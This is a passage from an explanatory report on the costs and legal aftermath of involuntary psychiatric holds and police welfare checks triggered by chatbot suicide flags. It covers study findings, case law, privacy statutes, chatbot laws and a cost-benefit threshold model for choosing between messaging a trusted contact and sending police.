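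The Americans with Disabilities Act applies to employers with at least 15 workers. It forbids firing someone because of a disability, and it may require an employer to allow time off as an accommodation. Firing a worker in the false belief that she has a serious mental illness may also be illegal. But a worker whose employer wrongly believes she is disabled has no right to accommodations, so the act may protect someone held by mistake less well than someone with a diagnosed illness.

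### What the Allegheny study found about earnings and housing

Emanuel and colleagues used the chance assignment of physicians to estimate what a hold does to earnings and employment in judgment-call cases.

| Quarter | Change in earnings | Change in share employed |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter of the evaluation | −$1,679 | −0.7 points |
| First quarter after | −$1,128 | −5.6 points |
| Second quarter after | −$1,036 | −4.0 points |
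| Third quarter after | −$548 | −11.2 points |

The first three drops in earnings are statistically significant. None of the changes in employment is significant at the 5% level, though the last one comes close. The estimated differences in earnings were tiny in the two quarters before the evaluation, as they should be if the comparison is fair.

The paper's 19% figure for the $1,128 loss mixes two groups. The loss is an average over everyone, with or without a job, but the $6,065 used for comparison is what people *with* jobs earned in the quarter before the evaluation. According to the paper's table, judgment-call patients would have earned an average of $1,253 in the next quarter if doctors had released them, so a hold reduced their earnings by 90%.

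A loss that large is hard to believe, and the figures for the quarter in which patients were evaluated imply that those held had negative earnings. The estimates are evidently imprecise. The 95% range for the $1,128 loss is about $160 to $2,090, and the researchers could match only 46.5% of their sample to earnings records. The study is reasonable evidence that holds reduce earnings, but not of the size of the reduction.

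The researchers found no significant loss of earnings among people held for five days or fewer, which suggests that the losses come mainly from longer stays. This finding doesn't rule out a loss from short holds, since a real loss is harder to detect in a smaller group.

A hold can also cause someone to lose their home. They may be unable to pay the rent, or their relatives or roommates may not want to live with someone a doctor has called dangerous. Among people who had not used a homeless shelter in the previous year, a hold raised the share who used one within a month from about 1.2% to 2.7%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on earnings, because the increase was significant only at the 10% level. After six months the difference was 0.9 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

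People already living in a shelter usually lose their place if they are away for even one night. The study included too few of them to measure the effect.

### Licenses and security clearances

There seem to be no published counts of people who lost a license or clearance because of a hold, so the evidence comes mostly from the rules on licenses and clearances.

Pilots who apply for a US medical certificate must report any hospital admission. Licensing boards for doctors and lawyers have often asked broadly about past mental health treatment, but many now ask only about conditions that currently affect someone's work. The US Justice Department encouraged this change in 2014, when it settled with Louisiana's Supreme Court over the questions the state asked would-be lawyers.

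The federal questionnaire for security clearances has asked whether the applicant has ever been hospitalized for a mental health condition, so Maya might have to explain her message about Friday to an investigator 20 years from now. Under the government's guidelines, a hospital stay can raise a concern, whether or not it was voluntary, but doesn't automatically disqualify anyone.

### Gun rights

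Federal law forbids gun possession by anyone who has been "committed to a mental institution". The regulations define this as a formal commitment by a court or other lawful authority, and exclude people in a hospital voluntarily or only for observation. A court-ordered extension of a hold therefore usually counts, but a short emergency hold often doesn't. In 2012, a federal appeals court ruled that an emergency hospitalization in Maine did not count because the patient had not been given a proper hearing.

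State law can be stricter.

| Law | Effect of an emergency hold alone |
|---|---|
| Federal | Usually no ban |
| Pennsylvania | A ban with no time limit, if the physician certified that inpatient care was necessary |
| California | A five-year ban if the hospital admits the person as a danger to themselves or others; a lifetime ban after a second such admission within a year |
| Florida | Usually no ban, though one can follow if the person agrees to voluntary treatment to avoid a court petition |

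In Pennsylvania, Maya could lose the right to own a gun because of one emergency physician's decision, without a court considering her case. This may be one of the most useful effects of a hold for someone in real danger, since it can limit access to guns in the risky months after discharge, but it is a lasting loss with no benefit for someone who was never in danger.

### Custody, education and medical records

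A judge in a custody dispute can usually consider a parent's mental health, so an ex-partner may bring up a hold. The Southern Poverty Law Center reports that caregivers may be less willing to take in a foster child who has had an involuntary examination, and that some foster children stay in a facility longer than necessary because they have nowhere else to go.

Students can miss classes and deadlines. Rooted in Rights' *The Costs of Burdening People With Medical Bills for Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization* describes a law student who couldn't re-enroll while committed and also lost their health insurance. According to the Southern Poverty Law Center, younger students sometimes miss weeks or months of school and may end up with lower grades or in less advanced classes. These are individual accounts, and nobody appears to have counted how often these things happen.

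A hold also stays in the hospital's records, which privacy law allows clinicians to share for treatment. A future doctor may read that Maya was once a danger to herself, with no mention of her job, and be quicker to hold her again. The Allegheny data are somewhat reassuring, because a hold had no measurable effect on whether someone had another evaluation. Physicians there also don't always see evaluations from other hospital systems.

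### Whether people stop talking about suicide

The most serious cost for suicide prevention may be that the person says less the next time. In *Cultivating Thoughtfulness in Involuntary Care*, published in Psychiatry at the Margins, psychiatrist Dinah Miller argues that fear of forced care may keep people from seeking help at all.

*Investigating the Impact of Involuntary Psychiatric Hospitalization on Youth and Young Adult Trust and Help-Seeking in Pathways to Care* (Nev Jones and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been involuntarily hospitalized at least once. About three-quarters said it had damaged their trust, including their willingness to disclose suicidal feelings. Some hid those feelings even from clinicians they continued to see.

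The study had no comparison group and no data on how open these people had been beforehand, but it suggests that some patients may keep their appointments after a hold and stop mentioning suicide. Billing records wouldn't show that change. Held patients in Allegheny used outpatient care about as often as similar patients whom doctors released, so holds there don't seem to have driven people away from care, but they may still have made some patients less open.

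One mother's account shows how families can lose trust in hospital care. Her son was handcuffed when he was taken to a hospital, North Carolina Health News (2020) reported. A few weeks after he came home, he began having flashbacks, nightmares and panic attacks. She decided not to take him back because she didn't want to put him through it again.

In a 2005 study cited by the Southern Poverty Law Center, 60% of psychiatric patients said they had been handcuffed during transport, 59% had been put in seclusion and 34% had been restrained. Many of these patients may have been hospitalized several times, so the figures don't measure the risk in a single hold.

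A hold can also damage trust within a family. Emanuel and colleagues heard many accounts of people who cut ties, or tried to, with the person who had referred them. For Maya, that would be her sister, the only person ChatGPT can alert if Maya is ever in real danger.

Morgan Shields, who studies the quality of inpatient psychiatric care, told MindSite News that too many patients lose trust in the system after bad experiences but that others have "really good experiences". Lewis still resents her hold but now gets outpatient care that has kept her out of the hospital.

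### Patients who later agree with the decision

For a 1999 paper, *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization*, researchers interviewed patients in Pennsylvania and Virginia soon after admission and again after discharge. Some had entered voluntarily. Of the patients who first said they didn't need to be in the hospital, 52% later said they had needed it. But patients who had felt coerced generally weren't grateful, even if they later thought the stay had been necessary.

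Studies limited to involuntary patients have found that views of the admission vary widely. In England, 40% of patients asked a year later for *Patients' Views and Readmissions 1 Year After Involuntary Hospitalisation* (Stefan Priebe and colleagues, 2009) considered their admission justified. *Patients' Views of Involuntary Hospital Admission After 1 and 3 Months* (Priebe and colleagues, 2010) covered 11 European countries and found that after three months, between 46% and 86% of patients, depending on the country, thought the admission had been right.

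Both European studies lost contact with many patients, and those who stayed in contact may have been more satisfied than the rest. A patient's opinion also can't show whether a hold was a mistake, since someone may come to believe they needed the hold because every doctor told them so.

Still, these results suggest that some people who object to a hold at the time may later stop seeing it as a wrong. They may not apply to people like Maya, since most patients in such studies had serious mental illnesses, and no study appears to have covered people whose hold began with a software flag.

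## Challenging a flag, a police visit or a hold

Maya can dispute the hold as soon as it begins, but most of the legal remedies that might help her take longer than a five-day hold.

### During the hold

Pennsylvania law requires the hospital to tell Maya why it is holding her and to let her use a phone. Her most useful call is probably to someone who knows about her job. If her manager confirms that Friday is her last day, a ward doctor can release her that afternoon without involving a court.

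She can also call a lawyer, but a court will appoint one for her only if the hospital applies to keep her past the fifth day. A judge or hearing officer must hold an informal hearing within 24 hours of the application. In Florida, the court appoints a public defender within one working day of a similar petition and holds a hearing within five. Because both states appoint a lawyer when the hospital asks for more time, someone who objects only to the first few days may never get a free one.

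The traditional remedy for unlawful detention is *habeas corpus*, a court order that requires whoever is holding a person to justify the detention. Florida lets a patient, relative or friend ask for one at any time. Maya could ask a Pennsylvania court for one, but she would have to find a lawyer and get a judge to consider her request within five days, from inside a locked ward. If the hospital releases her first, the judge will probably dismiss the case because she is no longer detained.

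Many holds end before a judge reviews them, apparently including about half of those in Allegheny County. Some patients also give up a hearing by agreeing to stay voluntarily, which can look like the fastest way home. In Pennsylvania, though, a hospital can require voluntary patients to agree to stay for up to 72 hours after they ask to leave.

A hearing doesn't always correct a mistake either. The Fourth Circuit's *Brandon Raub v. Michael Campbell* (2015) concerns a former Marine in Virginia whose Facebook posts about revenge and revolution alarmed two men he had served with. They told the FBI, and officers questioned him at his door. A detective then described the posts and Raub's behavior by phone to Michael Campbell, a mental health evaluator, who recommended detaining Raub before speaking to him. Campbell later interviewed Raub at the local jail, while Raub was shirtless and handcuffed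 to a bench.

Four days after the police took Raub away, a court held a hearing and ordered 30 days of treatment. Three days later it released him because the hospital's petition was "devoid of any factual allegations", a defect that was presumably already there at the hearing.

### Suing the hospital or physician

After her release, Maya could sue the physician for malpractice. She would normally have to prove that the physician's care fell below the standard of a competent doctor and that this harmed her. Pennsylvania's Mental Health Procedures Act makes this harder by protecting physicians who take part in these decisions unless they commit gross negligence or willful misconduct. The physician might lose that protection for signing the form without examining her, but almost certainly not for misjudging her condition after spending 20 minutes with her.

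This is a problem for people whose hold was a judgment call. Some physicians would have held them, so the hospital could easily find an expert to testify that the decision was reasonable.

A federal civil-rights suit is an alternative, but it can succeed only against people who act on behalf of the government. In *Benn v. Universal Health System* (2004), the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania ruled that a private hospital and its doctors were not acting on the government's behalf, even though they had used the state's commitment law.

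Pennsylvania's immunity also covers decisions to release someone. A receptionist wounded in the 2012 shooting at the Pittsburgh psychiatric hospital sued doctors who had considered having the gunman evaluated but had not started the process. The state's Supreme Court ruled against her in 2020. Doctors in Pennsylvania therefore have less legal reason to hold people in doubtful cases than their fear of lawsuits suggests, though even a suit that a doctor wins can take years.

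### Suing the police

Police officers do act for the government, so Maya could bring a civil-rights suit against them. Their main defense would be *qualified immunity*, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was already clearly established. In Raub's case, the Fourth Circuit quoted an earlier decision that officials aren't liable for "bad guesses in gray areas".

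That opinion also reviews the court's earlier decisions about psychiatric detentions, which give a fair idea of where the gray area lies.

| Case | What the officers had to go on | Immunity |
|---|---|---|
| *Gooden* (1992) | Neighbors' complaints about screams, which the officers also heard, and a woman who seemed to have been crying | Yes |
| *S.P.* (1998) | A woman in tears after an argument, who said she would have considered suicide if not for her children | Yes |
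| *Bailey* (2003) | A 911 report about a suicidal man, whom they found eating lunch and who denied it | No |
| *Cloaninger* (2009) | A reported threat, earlier threats, a belief that the man had guns, and a nurse's advice | Yes |

Maya's case looks much more like *S.P.* than *Bailey* because she cried and admitted that she wrote the message. It would resemble *Bailey* if the officers had taken her away because of her sister's call alone. Pennsylvania is outside the Fourth Circuit, so judges there don't have to follow any of these decisions.

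Raub lost his suit because no earlier case had clearly forbidden what Campbell did. The court chose not to decide whether Campbell had violated the Constitution, so the next person in Raub's position may lose for the same reason.

The person police had come to help fared better in the D.C. Circuit's *Matthew Corrigan v. District of Columbia* (2016). One night in February 2010, Corrigan, an Iraq war veteran, tried to call a line for veterans but reached a national suicide hotline by mistake. He told the volunteer he didn't intend to hurt himself or anyone else. She kept pressing him about his guns, which he said he had put away. He eventually hung up, turned off his phone and went to sleep.

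The volunteer called the police, and officers went to his home for an "Attempted Suicide". They surrounded it and evacuated the neighbors. His landlady told them it was a misunderstanding and he was probably asleep. He came out peacefully before dawn and refused to let them search his home, but they broke in twice without a warrant. The second time, they emptied his drawers and forced open locked boxes, where they found unregistered guns.

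He went to a veterans' hospital voluntarily, then spent about two weeks in custody on gun and ammunition charges. In 2012 a judge threw out the evidence and prosecutors dropped the charges. In November 2016, nearly seven years after the phone call, the appeals court ruled that the second search was unconstitutional and that believing there was an emergency did not by itself give the officers immunity. It sent the case back to a lower court, which still had to consider whether some officers could rely on their supervisor's orders.

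When officers lose immunity, the case against them can continue, but they haven't yet lost it. The same is true of two Florida decisions, including the Eleventh Circuit's *Susan Khoury v. The Miami-Dade County School Board* (2021). In that case, a school police officer detained a woman and sent her for an involuntary examination under the Baker Act. The court denied the officer immunity for false arrest but found that the school board was not liable, according to Bond Case Briefs' *Khoury v. Miami-Dade County School Board* (2021).

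*11th Circ. OKs Immunity Denial In Fla. Excessive Force Case* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Eleventh Circuit refused immunity to two officers over force used in another Baker Act detention. According to the court, the man said police had tased, punched and dragged him. His family had tied him up before calling 911, so he may well have needed help. As in Corrigan's case, the dispute was about what officers did after they arrived. Courts seem more willing to question a violent arrest or a destructive search than the original decision that someone might be suicidal.

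### Suing a school

The families' lawsuit against the Palm Beach County school district is probably the clearest example of a successful challenge. They recovered a total of $440,000, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *D.P. v. School Board of Palm Beach County*. The complaint alleged that the district had started at least 1,216 involuntary examinations over four school years, 252 of them on elementary school students, and that officers sometimes overruled the district's own mental health staff.

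The families got the money by accepting the district's offer rather than through a court ruling that the examinations were illegal. The judge had already dismissed the damages claims against individual officers because of qualified immunity. A disability rights group stayed in the case to seek changes in the district's policy. The judge dismissed its claims because it had not shown a concrete injury of its own, and the court did not order the district to do anything differently.

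That case did not involve monitoring software. A student flagged by software could also argue that the school had no right to read the message, but the law is unsettled. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026) contrasts *State v. Gaul*, in which a court allowed a school to scan email on its own servers because students had been warned, with *R.S. v. Minnewaska*, in which a court recognized a student's privacy in personal social media messages. Gaggle's monitoring falls between the two because it covers school accounts but continues at night and at home. The trial over monitoring in Lawrence, Kansas, may clarify the law.

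### What a company may tell the police

In Maya's case, OpenAI told only her sister. If it had given her messages to the police instead, she would have had little chance of winning a lawsuit.

The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's messages from disclosing them. But as the text on FindLaw shows, they may give messages to a government body if the company believes "in good faith" that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception in the U.S. Code covers other customer information, which might include a name and address.

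Good faith means the company must sincerely believe there is an emergency, even if it turns out to be wrong. A reviewer who honestly misread Maya's message would probably satisfy the law. The exception doesn't let a company send the messages themselves to a relative, though the user can consent to that.

The act may not cover chatbots, because a user writes *to* the company rather than through it to someone else. If it doesn't, the act places no limit on what the company may disclose.

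The emergency exception also doesn't require anyone to tell the user about the disclosure. Someone charged with a crime would probably learn about it from the evidence, but a welfare check usually leads to no charges. Maya might know only that two officers came to her door because of "a report".

The nearest thing to public oversight is a yearly report to Congress. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the Attorney General must report the number of accounts whose messages companies voluntarily disclosed to the Justice Department under the emergency exception. The report must also summarize the reasons for disclosure in cases that the department closed without charges. Those cases can include real emergencies as well as false alarms, because a suicidal person in danger usually hasn't committed a crime. The report also leaves out disclosures to local police, who make most welfare checks.

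### Correcting the records

Even if Maya never sues, she may want to remove the hold from her records. Each organization keeps its own records, and the rules differ between them.

Federal privacy rules let patients ask a hospital to amend their records, and the hospital normally has 60 days to answer. It can refuse if the record is accurate and complete. A note that the physician judged Maya to be a danger to herself accurately records that judgment, even if the judgment was wrong. If the hospital refuses, she can have a statement of disagreement added to the file, so a future doctor would at least read about her job.

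**Gun rights.** In Pennsylvania, Maya can ask a court to erase the State Police's record of the commitment on the grounds that the evidence was insufficient. But in *In re Vencil* (2017), the state's Supreme Court limited this review to the information the physician had at the time. A letter from her employer wouldn't help if the physician never saw it. She could also ask a court to restore her gun rights on the grounds that she can own a gun safely, without proving that the hold was a mistake. In California, someone with a five-year ban can request a hearing where the state must show they would be unlikely to use guns safely.

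Laws on sealing or erasing police records mostly deal with arrests and convictions. Maya was never arrested for a crime, so there may be no procedure for removing the report of the welfare check. If her neighbors or the next dispatcher see her address as one with a police history, she may have less recourse than someone whose criminal charge was dropped.

**The school.** The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) lets parents, or students who are at least 18, ask a school to correct a misleading record. If the school refuses, they can request a hearing and add a statement. An exception in the same law lets schools share student data with contractors such as Gaggle without parental consent, as Cai explains. Families can't sue under FERPA, and many don't know there is a flag to correct because schools often don't tell them about the monitoring.

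### What European and British law adds

A user in the European Union has stronger rights against the company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see the data a company holds about them, correct errors and, in some circumstances, have the data deleted. They can also claim compensation for distress when a company breaks the rules, even if they lost no money.

The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects. If it allows such a decision under a contract or with the person's explicit consent, the person can ask for human review and contest the result. A police visit is surely serious enough, but a company could argue that the restriction doesn't apply because a human reviewer decided to call the police.

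That answer may not always work. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another party relies heavily on it. If reviewers approve nearly everything the software flags, or spend only a few seconds on each case, a user could argue that the software really made the decision. No court appears to have tested this argument in a case about a suicide flag.

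Britain loosened its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 but kept tighter limits for sensitive data, including health data. An inference that someone is suicidal probably counts as health data. Neither system guarantees deletion, and a company may be able to keep a record for legal reasons. But a European user can at least demand to know what the flag recorded, which Maya may have no way to do.

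### Lawsuits over failing to intervene

Companies face much more legal pressure when they fail to act. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reported OpenAI's response that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and did not cause his death. OpenAI also said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted his chats selectively.

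In the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge grouped the Raine suit with 11 others in February and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had taken over the cases and approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

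Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted 13 new complaints against OpenAI in two days in October. Eight came from state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. Four came from individuals and will probably join the San Francisco group. One of these four is over the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped file them.

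A separate federal suit concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. In April a judge refused to pause it in favor of the state cases (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). None of these cases appears to have reached a verdict by early December 2026.

In most of the San Francisco cases, the families argue that ChatGPT was a defective product that encouraged dependence and responded badly to people in distress, not that OpenAI should have called the police. If they win, the obvious remedy would be a safer chatbot, which wouldn't necessarily lead to more welfare checks.

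The suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting instead challenge OpenAI's decision not to notify the police. Teachers, students and a principal argue that OpenAI could have prevented the attack by doing so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reported that the provincial government has also sued.

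These cases depend on whether OpenAI had a legal duty to warn anyone. US law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from someone else. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 California case about a therapist whose patient had threatened to kill a woman. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denies that it has any such duty, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If a court extended the *Tarasoff* rule to chatbot companies, they would have a strong reason to report doubtful cases more often, especially if nobody could sue them for reporting too many.

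No one appears to have won damages from a chatbot company in a US case over an unnecessary alert. This is partly because alerts are new and partly because lawsuits are expensive. The lawyers in the San Francisco cases expected to question at least 20 company employees and 15 experts. That expense makes sense for a group of deaths, but not for a five-day hold that cost someone a few thousand dollars. Maya would also have to discuss her mental health in public and persuade a jury that she would have been fine without the hold.

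### The argument for immunity

If people could easily sue over a mistaken report or hold, some who should act would hesitate. Judge Brown, dissenting in *Corrigan v. District of Columbia*, agreed that the second search was unconstitutional but would still have protected the officers from the lawsuit. Her opinion quotes an earlier judge's warning that people could die if police in an emergency deliberated like a court. For much the same reason, every US state protects people who report suspected child abuse in good faith.

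The opposite view is that immunity removes officials' reason to be careful. After Raub lost, John Whitehead, whose Rutherford Institute had supported his case, said such rulings give them an incentive to violate people's rights, according to River Cities' Reader.

The case for immunity seems strongest for someone like Maya's sister. She had little information and no power to detain anyone, and the law should encourage her to call. The case is weaker for an officer or physician who has met the person and can ask questions, and weaker still for a search after the emergency is over.

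The law could also compensate the injured person while still protecting individual officials. A city can't claim qualified immunity, but a plaintiff generally has to show that the city's policy or custom caused the violation, which is difficult when one officer makes one bad decision. If cities had to pay for such mistakes directly, Maya could get compensation without the officer at her door having to fear personal ruin. Cities might then press officers to be more cautious, so this would not entirely remove the trade-off.

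### What chatbot laws require

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. Both cover chatbots that can sustain a human-like relationship with a user, possibly including general-purpose ones such as ChatGPT.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| When a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer the user to a crisis service | Refer the user to a crisis service |
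| Publication | The company must publish its protocol | No similar requirement |
| Yearly report | Number of crisis referrals, starting in July 2027 | None |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day |

California's law as enacted doesn't require companies to notify parents or authorities, although ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reported that it would in some cases. A company can comply with either law by showing the user a helpline, so neither directly causes police visits.

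But both laws penalize companies only for doing too little. Neither requires companies to report false alarms, tell users that a person has reviewed their messages, or offer a way to appeal. California's yearly count will combine people in danger with people who were writing song lyrics. If a company's referrals double, it could have found twice as many people in crisis, or its software could have become worse at recognizing jokes. The state could tell which by requiring companies to have clinicians check a random sample of flagged conversations, as the Ash researchers did, and publish the share that were mistakes.

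## Weighing lives saved against harm done

A company can comply with every chatbot law and still have a policy that does more harm than good. To judge the policy, the company has to compare what intervening achieves for people in danger with what it does to everyone else. The result can be very different for a text message than for a police visit.

### When to act

Doctors face the same problem when they have to treat someone who may not be ill. The standard solution comes from *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). Applied to a flagged message, it needs three quantities:

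- *p* is the chance that the person is in real danger.
- *B* is the benefit of acting if they are.
- *H* is the harm of acting if they aren't.

On average, acting does good when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

Moving the terms with *p* to one side gives p × (B + H) > H, so the rule is to act when

p > H / (B + H)

The right-hand side is the threshold. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives a medical example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as doing an unnecessary invasive procedure. The threshold is then 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%, so a doctor should do the procedure if the chance of cancer is higher than that.

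*B* is easy to overestimate. It is much smaller than the value of a life, because many people in danger survive without help and intervening doesn't save all the others. *B* also has to match the definition of *p*. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, warn against counting the same risk twice. *B* must be lowered to reflect that most suicide attempts aren't fatal if *p* is the chance that someone will attempt suicide, but not if *p* is already the chance that they will die.

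### A message to a contact and a police visit

In this example, "danger" means the person will attempt suicide within a week unless someone intervenes. Benefits and harms are measured in days of ordinary life.

- About 9% of attempts are fatal, the figure used by Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*.
- A death costs 40 years, or 14,600 days, as Emanuel and colleagues assume for a typical death in their data. Preventing an attempt therefore saves about 1,300 days on average, ignoring injuries from attempts that people survive.
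- A message to a chosen contact prevents one attempt in ten. A needless message costs one day in worry and embarrassment.
- A police visit prevents three attempts in ten. A needless visit costs 20 days in fright and shame. One in four also leads to a hold, which costs another 40 days, so the average is 30.

The last two assumptions are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

| | Message to a contact | Police visit |
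|---|---|---|
| Benefit if the person is in danger (B) | 130 days | 390 days |
| Harm if they aren't (H) | 1 day | 30 days |
| Threshold, H / (B + H) | 0.8% | 7% |

The police visit is three times as effective as the message, but a needless visit does 30 times as much harm as a needless message. The threshold for sending police should therefore be about nine times as high as the threshold for sending the message.

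Even a 7% threshold is too low if a message is also possible, because that is only the point above which a visit is better than doing nothing. Compared with a message, a visit adds 260 days of benefit and 29 days of harm, so it is the better choice only when the chance of danger is above 10%.

The next table shows the overall effect of each response on 1,000 flagged people.

| People in danger among 1,000 flagged | Everyone's contact gets a message | Everyone gets a police visit |
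|---|---|---|
| 5 | 345 days lost | 27,900 days lost |
| 30 | 2,930 days gained | 17,400 days lost |
| 200 | 25,200 days gained | 54,000 days gained |

In the middle row, the same software, equally accurate, can support a good policy or a terrible one, depending on the response to a flagged message. This is why *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* argues that no single threshold is right for a model. It suggests that a doctor might set a higher threshold for admitting a patient who has strong support at home.

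The result for police visits depends heavily on whether holds cause deaths. If a needless hold adds one death per 100, as the main Allegheny estimate suggests for judgment-call cases, the harm of a needless visit rises from 30 days to about 67. The police visit is then better than the message only above 20%.

People also differ in how much they mind each kind of mistake. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for this by multiplying the harm by a weight the patient chooses. If Maya thinks a needless police visit is three times as bad as assumed here, her threshold for a visit rises from 7% to 19%. An adult could state such a preference when naming a trusted contact, long before any crisis.

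### When to ask first

The 1980 paper on thresholds also covers cases where a doctor can order a test before deciding whether to treat. The doctor should do nothing if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treat immediately if it is above an upper one, and test first if it is in between.

For a flagged message, the test is a conversation. Suppose a counselor speaks to all 1,000 people in the middle row of the table, recognizes 24 of the 30 who are in danger, and clears 90% of the other 970. That leaves 121 people, of whom 24 (20%) are in danger. Sending police only to those 121 gains about 6,450 days, whereas sending police to everyone loses 17,400. The conversations also do some harm, but probably much less than the 879 police visits they avoid.

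Asking first is a mistake if someone has already attempted suicide, because the delay may kill them.

### What the Allegheny figures imply

The Allegheny study allows a similar calculation with real data. Of every 100 people whom physicians evaluate, about 43 are judgment-call cases. A hold raises their risk of dying by suicide or overdose within three months by an estimated 1.0 percentage point. Holding all 43 instead of releasing them would add about 0.43 deaths.

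Holding the other 57 people might save lives. To offset the extra deaths, these holds would have to prevent 0.43 deaths, which means lowering the group's average risk of death by at least 0.75 percentage points. If nearly every physician would release seven of the 57, only 50 holds could offset the deaths, and the required reduction would be 0.86 points.

This calculation assumes that the study's estimate is correct. It counts only deaths by suicide or overdose within three months and leaves out effects on liberty, earnings and violence. The estimate's 95% range is 0.2 to 1.8 points, so the required reduction could be anywhere from 0.15 to 1.4 points.

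A reduction of 0.75 percentage points is plausible for people who have just attempted suicide. In the study of veterans' emergency visits, hospitalization within a day of an attempt was associated with 7 to 10 fewer people per 100 making another attempt in the next year. If 9% of those attempts would have been fatal, that is 0.6 to 0.9 fewer deaths per 100 people.

Saving lives in clear cases wouldn't justify holds in doubtful ones. A hospital can hold people in clear cases and release those in doubtful ones, which keeps the benefit and avoids any extra deaths the doubtful holds would cause. Weighing the lives saved against those deaths matters only if the hospital must hold either everyone or nobody.

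The figure of 0.43 deaths is also probably too high. If held and released patients died at about the same rate, as the simple comparison suggests, there were only about 0.4 deaths per 100 people in the whole sample. But the study's estimates imply 0.47 deaths among the 43 judgment-call patients alone, even if doctors had released all of them. This group can't have more deaths than the whole sample, so the two figures can't both be exactly right. The estimates have wide margins of error, so the true risks in this group are most likely lower than estimated.

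### The study's own costing exercise

Emanuel and colleagues also express the harm in dollars. They apply their 12-month estimates to about 1,663 first-time evaluations a year, of which 43% are judgment calls.

| Item | Estimate |
|---|---|
| One hospitalization, at 12.5 days on average | $8,375 |
| Extra violent crimes per year, assuming half of the extra charges reflect real crimes | About 12, costing $1.4 million |
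| Extra deaths per year | About 17, costing $66.7 million |

Holding all of the roughly 715 judgment-call patients would also cost about $6 million in hospital care. At Ross and colleagues' prices, the same money would pay for an assessment and follow-up calls for about 35,000 people.

Deaths make up nearly the whole total, so the result depends on the study's least certain estimate. The 17 deaths are the difference between holding every judgment-call patient and holding none. Doctors in the county hold 78% of the people they evaluate. If they hold all of the clear cases, who are 57 of every 100 people evaluated, then they hold only about half of the judgment-call patients, and current practice would account for about half of the 17 deaths.

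The researchers start by valuing a life at $10 million, then reduce this to about $3.9 million because health economists count a year with severe mental illness as less than a year in full health. To keep the estimate low, the researchers apply this reduction to everyone, though only about half of those evaluated had such a diagnosis. Without it, the deaths would cost about $170 million.

That caution makes sense when the aim is to avoid exaggerating harm, but it would be a bad way to set a threshold for help, because saving someone with schizophrenia would count for less than half as much as saving someone else.

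### Whether early contact prevents suicide

The best evidence for acting early comes from trials of mild, voluntary help. One common form is a *safety plan*, a short written list of a person's warning signs, ways to cope, people to call and steps to make their surroundings safer. Other forms include follow-up phone calls and caring messages, which express concern without requiring anything in return.

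*Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* reviewed 36 randomized trials with 9,552 adults who had attempted suicide. In the 23 trials that measured further attempts, brief contact reduced the odds of another attempt by 28%, with a 95% range of 5% to 46%. If 15 in 100 people would make another attempt without brief contact, about 11 would do so with it. Results varied considerably between trials, and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate.

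Safety planning has somewhat stronger results. *Safety Planning for Youth in the Emergency Department Who Have Suicide Risk* cites a 43% lower risk of suicidal behavior among adults, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 59%. The evidence for young people is weaker because the studies are smaller and less rigorous.

That paper also describes a 2018 study of veterans as a randomized trial, but *Mental health app crisis support assessment framework* calls it quasi-experimental, meaning that patients weren't randomly assigned to treatment. Among the study's 1,640 emergency patients, those who got a safety plan and follow-up calls were about 45% less likely to show suicidal behavior over six months. Some of that difference may therefore reflect differences between the patients or hospitals rather than the effect of the plan and calls.

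A more recent randomized trial, *Safety Planning vs Standard Care for Suicide Prevention After Pretrial Jail Detention*, recruited 800 people at risk of suicide while they were in jail and followed the 655 who were released. Over 12 months, those offered a safety plan with phone calls had 42% fewer "suicide events" than those who got enhanced standard care alone.

The closest parallel to automated flagging is a trial in eight emergency departments, where staff screened every adult patient for suicide risk and made safety plans. Suicides and suicide-related health care visits fell by 43%. This is good evidence that screening many people can help when the response is mild. But these patients were already in a hospital, where staff could talk to the ones they identified.

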